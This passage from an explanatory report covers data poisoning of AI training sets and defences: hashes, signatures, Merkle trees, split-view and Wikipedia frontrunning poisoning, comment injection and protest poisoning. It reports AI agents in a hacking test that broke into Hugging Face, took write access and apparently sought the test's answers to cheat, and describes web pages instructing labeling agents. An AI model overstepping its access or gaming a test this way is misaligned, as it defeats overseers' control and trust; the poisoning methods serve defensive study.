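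It gave far less protection against insecure code. After 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code is easier to teach because the model can already write it and only has to become more likely to do so, whereas a new animal contradicts what the model has learned.

Ordinary ratings did not weaken the attack much either. In a test with false financial headlines, the untouched model picked the false option 34% of the time, and this rose to 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as it did in the 250-document study.

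The results depend on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% on the two-option test and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to the main results, but the numbers are much smaller. They also tested open models, not commercial products, whose developers may filter ratings before using them.

The most obvious access control for user ratings is a limit on how many from one account can enter training. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to add 200 poisoned ratings. That stops a casual attacker, but probably not someone willing to buy accounts in bulk. The NSA and its partners say that developers should hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data. Following this advice strictly would rule out training on raw ratings, since few developers would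 let an anonymous stranger add 200 documents to a fine-tuning set.

### Agents that write data

Developers can also give write access to AI agents that label, clean or generate training examples. Unlike a script, such an agent may change its behavior because of text in the data it reads. For example, a web page could contain instructions to mark certain documents as high quality, and the agent might follow them. A sensible safeguard is to apply Biba's low-water mark policy, so that an agent that has read untrusted pages can propose changes to the approved dataset but not make them.

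OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the data that shapes an agent's behaviour. Using two copies of the same model as writer and reviewer is a poor way to separate those roles, because text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. A single failure could then compromise both approvals, as with the shared administrator account.

Agents can also obtain access that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers to download. The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents had inferred the test's solutions might be stored on Hugging Face and were trying to cheat.

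Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset caused the company's own processing software to run the attackers' code. From that one machine, the attackers' agents collected passwords and keys, then moved into several internal clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one shared credential gave full administrator rights over a cluster. No one should be able to reach such a credential from a machine that opens untrusted files.

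The company announced on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. To reconstruct the agents' actions, it used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of them. It also said that it had verified that its published software packages were clean. It did not say in its disclosure that it had verified the hosted datasets or compared them with earlier copies. Investigators could therefore have missed tampering if their records were incomplete.

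Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's longer report. The agents reached five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and they also obtained write permissions. The company found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, and no database writes from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to release an unauthorised change.

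The agents seem to have been trying to read answers and had little reason to alter anyone's training data, so the incident is poor evidence that the company's controls would have stopped an attacker who wanted to alter it. A developer who had recorded hashes of a hosted dataset before July could check for changes without relying on the company's logs.

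## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Hashes and signatures let a developer detect and refuse a file that has been edited, although they don't prevent the edit itself. They work even if the access rules failed, as long as the developer has a trustworthy record to compare the file with.

### File hashes

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The publisher posts this hash, and a downloader runs the same function on their copy and compares the results. For example, NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, an entry in the US government's data catalogue, is a small text file containing the hash of an archive of CT scans.

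A matching hash proves that the copy is identical, bit for bit, to the file that was originally hashed, but it doesn't prove who computed the hash. If the file and its hash are on the same server, an intruder can replace both, and the check will still succeed. A hash from a separate source, such as a published paper or an earlier download, gives better protection.

### Signed lists of hashes

A digital signature connects a hash to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can feasibly make one.

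A dataset may contain millions of files, so the publisher normally signs a list of their hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format for such lists, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. One signature covers the hashes of every file in a bundle, which can include model weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the data.

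The software for this format first checks the signature on the list, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the listed one, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. If someone swaps the contents of two files, both therefore fail the check, even though both hashes are on the list.

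A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed the list of file hashes and that the listed files match it, but not that the list is current. An attacker who can't forge a signature could still supply an older signed version that contains an error the publisher has since corrected. The checking program can also miss an extra file if it looks only at files on the list.

Signing is newer for datasets than for software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software, named datasets as a future extension. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a way to cover models and datasets in a single list. The June 2025 format can include datasets, but Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add fields for a model's training data sources. A valid signature on a model may therefore identify its publisher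 but not its training data. OpenSSF warns that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original dataset, then having each person who revises it sign the new version. An investigator could then trace each revision to a key, though perhaps not to the person who used it.

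### Merkle trees

Someone who wants to check one record against a signed list of a billion hashes has to download the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each record, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose a dataset has the four records 12, 25, 31 and 48. In a toy scheme, the hash of a record x is the last two digits of 7x + 3, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is the last two digits of 3a + 7b + 1. Someone then changes the third record from 31 to 32.

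| Part of the tree | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of record 1 | 87 | 87 |
| Hash of record 2 | 78 | 78 |
| Hash of record 3 | 20 | 27 |
| Hash of record 4 | 39 | 39 |
| Hash of records 1 and 2 together | 08 | 08 |
| Hash of records 3 and 4 together | 34 | 55 |
| Root | 63 | 10 |

The edit changes every hash on the path from record 3 to the root and no others. Someone who knows only the original root, 63, can check that record 3 is 31 by using two more hashes, 39 and 08. The record hashes to 20, which combines with 39 to give 34, and 08 combines with 34 to give 63. Checking one record in a dataset of 2.3 billion would take 32 such hashes, or about a kilobyte with SHA-256.

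The toy functions are useless for security because record 131 also has the hash 20, so an attacker could replace record 31 with it without changing the root. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that nobody can feasibly find such a substitute.

Some systems use a simpler arrangement with only one layer. According to Dropbox's *Content Hash*, Dropbox splits a file into 4 MB blocks, hashes each block and then hashes all the results together. To check one block of a one-terabyte file this way, a program would need about 238,000 block hashes, compared with 18 hashes for a Merkle tree.

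A successful Merkle check proves that a record was at a particular place in the dataset when someone computed the root, but not anything about the other records or whether anyone trained a model on them.

### Transparency logs

A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, can sign two different lists and send each to different people, and both signatures will be valid. Transparency logs record signatures in public, which makes this easier to notice.

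A transparency log is an append-only log that anyone can read. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. When the tree grows, the operator also publishes a short proof that the old entries are still there. If the operator shows two people different histories, they can discover this by comparing roots.

With Sigstore, the program that trains a model obtains a certificate tied to its identity or its developer's. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's log, and the model's files include proof of the log entry, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

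A successful check proves that the signing event is in the public log. An insider who can obtain the right certificate can still sign a model, but not in secret. Sigstore describes monitoring the log as a way to ensure that a rogue insider "cannot release new models" under the company's signature, but monitoring detects such a release only if someone at the company reads the log and recognises that nobody approved it.

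Carlini and colleagues want a similar log for datasets that consist of web addresses. If every address, caption and hash were public, a compromised maintainer could not secretly send one developer a different list from everyone else's.

### Split-view poisoning

Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the training images it hosted. This attack is called split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainers and later downloaders see different content at the same address. A paper released in 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 showed that the attack was possible. It estimated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large sets of captioned images, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images).

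Carlini and colleagues originally studied ten datasets, then added three that came out after the first version of their paper. They report minimums for the share of each dataset that someone could buy control of for $1,000.

| Dataset | Year | Size (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |
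| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
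| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes |

An attacker gains little if everyone already has a copy of the dataset. To see whether people were still downloading these datasets, the team bought six expired domains for each of the original ten and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset and sent them few unrelated requests. Over six months, they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because their server returned an error instead of an image.

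They tested the likely effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, so the team chose image addresses whose existing captions suited the attack. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, replacing 1,000 images made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. In all but the two smallest datasets in the table, $1,000 would buy control of more than 1,000 images, although an attacker would also need captions that fit.

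To check for real attacks, the team looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the team checked domains with more than ten images. One matched, but it belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, so the team inspected a sample of a few thousand and found none that looked malicious.

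This is decent evidence that no large attack of this kind happened before the search. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, because 1,000 images could easily be on domains outside the sample. The search could also have missed an attacker who hacked a website without buying its domain.

After the team warned the maintainers, six of the datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

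### Lists of links in 2025 and 2026

Developers still publish and use datasets made of links. *Questions, answered*, a page from the German non-profit LAION, explains that the LAION datasets contain links and descriptions but no original images. Publishing the images themselves would be the simplest defence, but the usual reasons not to are copyright, privacy and storage costs.

LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version of its largest image dataset, after removing 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the dataset includes a hash of each image file beside its web address. Developers who download the images can therefore check each file against its hash.

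LAION's *Open by default* lists a newer dataset with 1.3 billion links to videos on particular platforms, along with 80 million downloaded videos. A major video platform is unlikely to let its domain expire and be bought by someone else, so most of the risk from the links would come from the platform or from whoever controls an uploader's account.

Download checks can catch broken files without detecting tampering. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident images, from a list of web addresses. Its program saved each image under a temporary name and renamed it only after confirming that the download was complete. When a link was dead, the program tried others until it had exactly 100,000 images. This process keeps out broken files and error pages, but a complete image from a new domain owner would pass unless the program also compared it with a hash of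 the original image.

The NSA and its partners endorsed hashes for link lists in 2025. They also want the people who compile such lists to download the content again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed. For general web crawls, they acknowledge there is no original, inspected version to hash. A developer can hash a crawl once it arrives, but this protects only against later changes.

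### The price of an exact match

About 2.9 million Conceptual Captions 3M images were still online in 2023, but 1.8 million of them (62%) no longer matched their hashes. A strict check would reject those images.

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on domains for this dataset and gains control of 0.08% of it, or about 2,600 images. The check would keep all of them out, but for each one it would also drop roughly 700 other images that are almost certainly harmless. The loss may also be uneven. If one large website re-encodes all its photographs, the check drops every image from that site.

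A perceptual hash seems to avoid this problem because it summarises how an image looks. Similar images have similar hashes, so the developer accepts any image whose hash is close enough to the original's. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes for this reason. A resized photograph would usually pass, and an advertisement that had replaced it would usually fail.

Some poisoned images differ from the originals by amounts too small to see. The altered dog photo that makes a model misclassify a cat looks like an ordinary dog photo, and perceptual hashes tolerate such small changes. Attackers can also design a quite different image with nearly the same perceptual hash as the original. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

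A stricter threshold would catch more of these changes, but it would bring back the false alarms. A search of LAION-400M that used a strict threshold and compared summaries of image content instead of exact bytes flagged 183 million images as changed, or 45% of the dataset. Perceptual hashes are useful for spotting careless replacements and deciding which images a person should inspect first, but they are a poor basis for accepting images automatically.

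### What can still go wrong

An attacker may replace data before anyone hashes it. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire. If a maintainer waits until the end of collection to compute hashes, and downloads the images again to do so, the hashes may match an attacker's replacements instead of the original images.

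A hash may also cover the wrong data. Before the warning, the maintainers of LAION-5B had released a version with hashes of each image's web address and caption. These could reveal a changed caption but not a changed image. Even a correct hash of a document can mislead. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) demonstrates that one unchanged PDF can show one text to a human reviewer and give another to a model.

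An attacker who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures. Short-lived certificates reduce the damage because a stolen certificate soon expires, but they don't help if the attacker has taken over the account that requests new ones. The log then records the attacker's signature as an ordinary signing event, and the developer has to notice that nobody in the company made it.

People may not check the hashes. Only one popular PubFig script could verify them, and it required users to run a separate program after the download. The check in img2dataset is better, but developers still have to turn it on.

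Files can change between the check and their use. If an engineer verifies a dataset on Monday and training starts on Friday, anyone with write access has four days to edit it. The NSA and its partners advise checking the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database, and aborting the run if the check fails. Hashing each file as the training program reads it is more thorough. Programs such as img2dataset resize images after downloading them, so the stored version no longer matches the original hash. The developer has to check the original before resizing, then record a new hash for the result.

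A provenance record can be accurate even if the content it describes is false. For example, a site owner can attach a valid content credential to false data. Credentials are still useful for tracing individual files because, unlike a signature on a whole dataset, a credential can be attached by an image's creator and stay with the file through several collections. This could help a developer tell a news agency's original photograph from an altered copy.

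But an attacker can remove the credential, and as long as many legitimate images have none, the developer can't treat its absence as evidence of tampering. The agencies pair credentials with fact-checking and comparison of sources, which is sensible because credentials can't replace either.

### Proving which data trained a model

All of these checks apply to stored data, so they can't show that the training program used it. Someone who edits the loading code could add documents to a run while every stored file still matches its hash.

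*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that let an outside auditor check a developer's account of a training run. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the auditor looks for signs that the account is false.

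The first safeguard fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed s, which the developer must compute from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a short random number that the developer chooses. Changing one bit of one example gives a new seed, and therefore a completely different order. If a developer trained on one dataset and later claimed to have used another, the checkpoints would not match the order required for the second.

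The next test uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. M tends to jump just after the model trains on d, then fades. If the jump is missing, the model probably didn't train on d when the developer claims it did. The auditor can also look for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrain suspicious segments to see whether the results match.

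The memorisation and ordering tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training when the auditor samples 1% of the examples, and retraining segments adds more. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, the tests detected accounts that joined two separate runs or included invented checkpoints, as well as cases where the developer had left out some of the claimed data.

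Unrecorded additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of documents they don't know about. The team added data to one of 18 segments, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of a different kind. The memorisation test missed both additions, but the changes between checkpoints were suspiciously large, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem.

A backdoor can need far less data than that. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study contained about 420,000 tokens, less than one batch in this experiment. If such a small addition left no visible trace, an auditor who retrained three of the 18 segments at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking the segment that contained it. Even then, the difference might be too small to distinguish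 from the normal variation between computers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

Cryptographic proofs could close this gap. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, such as a Merkle root, then proves that running the declared training procedure on that dataset produced the finished model. If the proof covers every step, a developer who trained on even one unrecorded document can't feasibly produce a valid proof.

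*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this could work for a language model. The developer commits to a hash of every example and to a record of the data sources and preparation code. A shared random seed can determine the batches, so the auditor can work out which examples belong in each. The developer then proves that each training step used permitted examples and changed the model correctly, and combines these proofs into one. To reduce the work, the method trains only a small set of parameters instead of the whole model.

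The computation that proofs require is still the main obstacle. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports times for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The calculation took 1.5 seconds and proving it took 16.7 seconds. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, only 0.3 seconds less than repeating the calculation.

Proving training takes much longer for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for the image model VGG-11. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and each step for a large language model would probably take longer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs.

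Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how well a finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses test inputs, and the developer proves the model's performance on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method stops the developer from swapping in a different model for the test, but it doesn't cover the training data. A backdoored model would pass if the auditor's inputs didn't contain the trigger.

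Proofs about committed data are also useful after someone discovers an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request a calculation on the committed dataset and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. An auditor who learned of a trigger phrase could find out how many training documents contained it without seeing them.

Even a complete proof does not show that the committed data was good. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies these proofs to a method based on decision trees, requires the developer to know a dataset that produces the model under the declared procedure. A poisoned dataset can meet this requirement as well as a clean one. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the developer can freely choose or forge the committed dataset.

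Special hardware is likely to be a faster alternative to mathematical proofs. The NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves, which isolate a program and its data from the rest of the computer. Some enclaves can also sign a statement of which program they ran. If that program hashes every example as it reads it, the signed result can connect the data to the training run. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the key inside the chip and the program that did the hashing.

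## Choosing sources and timing collection

Hashes, signatures and proofs can show that a training set matches the one that was recorded, but not that the recorded data was harmless. A developer can make tampered data less likely to enter the set by choosing where and when to collect it. These choices do not stop attackers from corrupting the sources, and each one reduces the data's coverage, freshness or diversity.

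### Trusted sources and older text

An allowlist names the only websites from which a developer accepts data. An attacker must then get text onto one of those sites, rather than onto any page a crawler might find. But a short list excludes most of the web. Graf and colleagues point out that in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models, 97% of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 0.067% come from Wikipedia. By the usual rule, a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of text, far more than people could read and approve.

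A longer allowlist recovers some coverage, but nobody can vet thousands of sites well, and Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". A cautious developer will probably favour large publishers over forums, personal sites and sites in less common languages. Carlini and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that filters applied without careful analysis tend to "censor and erase marginalized experiences", and a hastily written allowlist could do the same.

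Many operators of good sites no longer want them on a list of approved sources. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on C4, an older web corpus, which found that more than 28% of the corpus's most important and best-maintained sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. The sites that remain may also carry text from strangers. A newspaper's articles can be reliable while its comment section is open to anyone, and a listed domain can expire and pass to a new owner.

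A crawl saved before an attack began also avoids the corrupted text, and researchers have had years to find problems in older crawls. But an old crawl contains nothing about later events, medicines or software, so a model trained only on it would give outdated answers. A sensible compromise is to take most of the text from an old crawl and the recent part from a short list of approved sources. Developers can then focus their vetting on the newest data, which nobody else has had time to check.

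### Edits that outlive their reversal

Wikipedia shows why the timing of collection matters. Anyone can edit it, but moderators usually undo malicious edits within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and publishes regular snapshots instead. But an attacker who can predict roughly when the next snapshot will reach an article can edit the article shortly beforehand, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if a moderator reverses it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

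"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated in 2023 that an attacker who made malicious edits just before Wikipedia copied each article for its public snapshots could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. The researchers made no edits because they thought that would be unethical. They studied 18 months of real edits and measured how long editors took to reverse bad ones. Half of the reversals came within about five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour. The researchers based their estimate on these times and on the uncertainty in predicting when Wikipedia would copy each article.

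The true figure could be lower than 6.5%. Wikipedia limits how quickly people can edit and bans abusive IP addresses, so an attacker is unlikely to get bad edits into that much of it. The researchers also used hindsight to choose the best timing for their hypothetical attacker.

Other assumptions push the estimate down. When the copying time was uncertain, the researchers assumed the case least favourable to the attacker. They also allowed only one attempt per article, though a real attacker could keep trying. They measured delays only for edits that were later reversed, so their data left out subtle falsehoods that no editor noticed. The estimate is best read as evidence that the attack was practical, since even a small fraction of the estimated 6.5% would be far more than the few hundred documents that some backdoors need.

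The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Some of the lowest figures may be misleading, because when people rarely edit an encyclopedia, as with the Slovak and Slovenian ones, researchers have less evidence of when the copying happened, and their cautious method gives a very low estimate.

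The weakness is worse for multilingual models because they tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The training data for multilingual BERT, for example, consisted entirely of Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Random and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes that Wikipedia could make. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a long period. An attacker who doesn't know when an article's turn will come has to keep the malicious edit in place for the whole period to be sure of success. If the copying takes T hours and moderators reverse the edit after R hours, the chance that the snapshot catches it is about R/T. With an average review time of 2.5 hours and copying spread over 24 hours, the share of articles protected is

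1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The remaining 10% is larger than the 6.5% estimated for the undefended encyclopedia, but this doesn't show that the defence makes matters worse, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum for an attacker with imperfect predictions. Without the defence, an attacker who could predict the collection time exactly would succeed almost every time.

The 90% figure is probably slightly too high. According to the same study, about a tenth of reversals took more than a day. Those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and many others took more than an hour, so the true average must be more than 2.5 hours.

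An average also hides large differences between articles. An edit that lasts five minutes has about a 0.3% chance of getting into a 24-hour random snapshot, but one that lasts 12 hours has a 50% chance. An attacker can choose articles where edits last. They can also use several accounts to restore an edit each time a moderator removes it, which may keep it on the page for most of the day.

The second proposal is to hold each copied article back for a while and apply any reversals that trusted moderators make in the meantime. In the English Wikipedia data, lengthening this window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted moderators' changes can be applied, because otherwise an attacker could delete good text during the waiting period.

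Neither change reduces coverage, and a day's delay hardly matters for a model that takes months to build. But even if each alone cuts the risk to a tenth, combining them would not cut it to a hundredth, because an edit that survives for more than a day gets past both.

Articles that get little attention and encyclopedias with few moderators remain the most exposed to tampering. But an edit that looks correct to people and still affects what a model learns could get through anywhere, particularly if the attacker introduces it gradually. Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and researchers there acknowledged it.

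Without waiting for Wikipedia to act, developers can compare two snapshots of it taken weeks apart and keep only the passages that appear in both. This would remove most edits that moderators had reversed in between. The resulting data is a few weeks less current and lacks passages that honest editors have just rewritten. The method works badly for the rest of the web, where most pages have no moderators and a falsehood can stay online for years.

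### Agreement between independent sites

A developer can also refuse to rely on any single page. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating his claims. This was too fast for ordinary retraining, so the app had probably found the page through a live web search. Training a model on the page would be the same mistake, because no other site supported the claim.

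If a developer accepts a claim only when ten independent sites make it, someone planting a false claim needs ten websites that appear to have different owners. That should stop a prankster, but it might not stop a government or a large company.

Independent sites are difficult to identify. News sites reprint the same agency report, and many pages copy Wikipedia, so one malicious edit could spread to ten sites without the attacker doing anything more. An attacker could also post the same claim in the comment sections of ten unrelated websites. A developer who counts how many sites agree on a claim should exclude comments and treat near-identical passages as one source.

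Requiring a statement to appear on several sites makes the training data much less diverse, because many true statements appear on only one. A village newspaper may be the only source for a local election, and a rare language may have only a handful of websites. If the rule required ten sites for everything, the training data would contain very little about villages, though it would still cover celebrities well. New discoveries also start in one place, so the developer has to wait for other sites to repeat them before including them.

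The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary text. A program can search other sites for the same image and caption, but a web page may contain 50 claims that other sites word differently. Carlini and colleagues leave applying the rule to text for future work. The rule would not stop most backdoors either, because a document that pairs a trigger with gibberish contains no claim to check. Cross-site agreement is therefore best suited to image captions and to factual claims that would do serious damage if they were false.

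### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could plant text through public comment sections, and how much of it would reach a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chance that a page has comments, the chance that a planted comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

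Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

The researchers then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. The rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Removing duplicates made no difference. Overall, 5.5% of the pages got through, so the full calculation is

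0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need roughly 6,300 comments, which automated tools could easily post.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their ordinary comments intact. They mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, such as being in another language. Filtering this way reduces the number of poisoned documents but does little to reduce their share of the corpus.

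The estimate of 0.13% could be too high because it assumes an attacker can post wherever comments exist. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. Some of those sites may also have bot protections that don't show up in a saved page. The results come from one set of filters, and a commercial developer's crawler may visit different pages.

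Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of planted text more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Random characters meant to teach a model gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. Examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests kept their harmful content in 70% of cases, but kept their trigger in 6.7%. A fluent claim that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems to work well against crude triggers but poorly against false claims written in ordinary prose.

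Online advertisements did not give the attacker a workable way to insert text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, the advertisements usually appeared in separate frames that the text extractor could not read.

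The team also tested whether such comments would affect a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this effect, lowering the preference to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tended to remove more of the effect in larger models.

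A developer can avoid much of this risk by removing comments before training, or by filtering them separately from the main text. Removing all comments would lose some useful material, since they often correct an article's mistakes or contain the only working answer to a technical question. A less drastic option is to remove comments only from pages that allow posting without an account. Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and removing repetitive comments.

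### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly publish poisoned data because they want AI models to get worse. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared around the start of 2026, generates text and code containing deliberate errors. Owners of participating websites redirect AI crawlers from their pages to the service. In the terms used earlier, this is data poisoning but not tampering, since the owners decide what their sites publish.

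According to Futurism, the project's stated reason is that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". Its organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who is now one of its leading critics. A person involved told The Register that the technology has spread worldwide and nobody can stop it, so "what's left is weapons". 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, a Croatian news report, adds that the organisers consider regulation too slow. If they are right about the danger, making models unreliable could delay it when laws would not.

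Other opponents of AI have more immediate complaints. Artists object that companies train models on their work without permission, and some use tools such as Nightshade, which subtly alters images to mislead models trained on them. Website owners object to the bots that collect the data. Techdirt's *scraping* describes AI crawlers that slow sites down or knock them offline, leaving owners to pay for upgrades they may not be able to afford. Some owners respond with "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

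The main objection is that protesters can't aim poison only at the companies they dislike. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts that artists have good reason to be angry, but warns that poisoned data could affect AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. 24sata points to the harm to ordinary people who rely on AI for searches and summaries, and to legal and ethical questions. The objection is strong because anyone can train on Common Crawl, including universities and small companies with much less money for filtering than OpenAI or Google.

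A second objection is that the tactic doesn't address the protesters' complaints. In the Polish article *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that the motives need not be criminal but doubts that poisoning really resists the exploitation of creative work. A worse model doesn't pay the artists whose work it used, and it may fill the web with even more false material. The objection applies less to the organisers of Poison Fountain, who aim to damage the models.

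### How far the protest text has travelled

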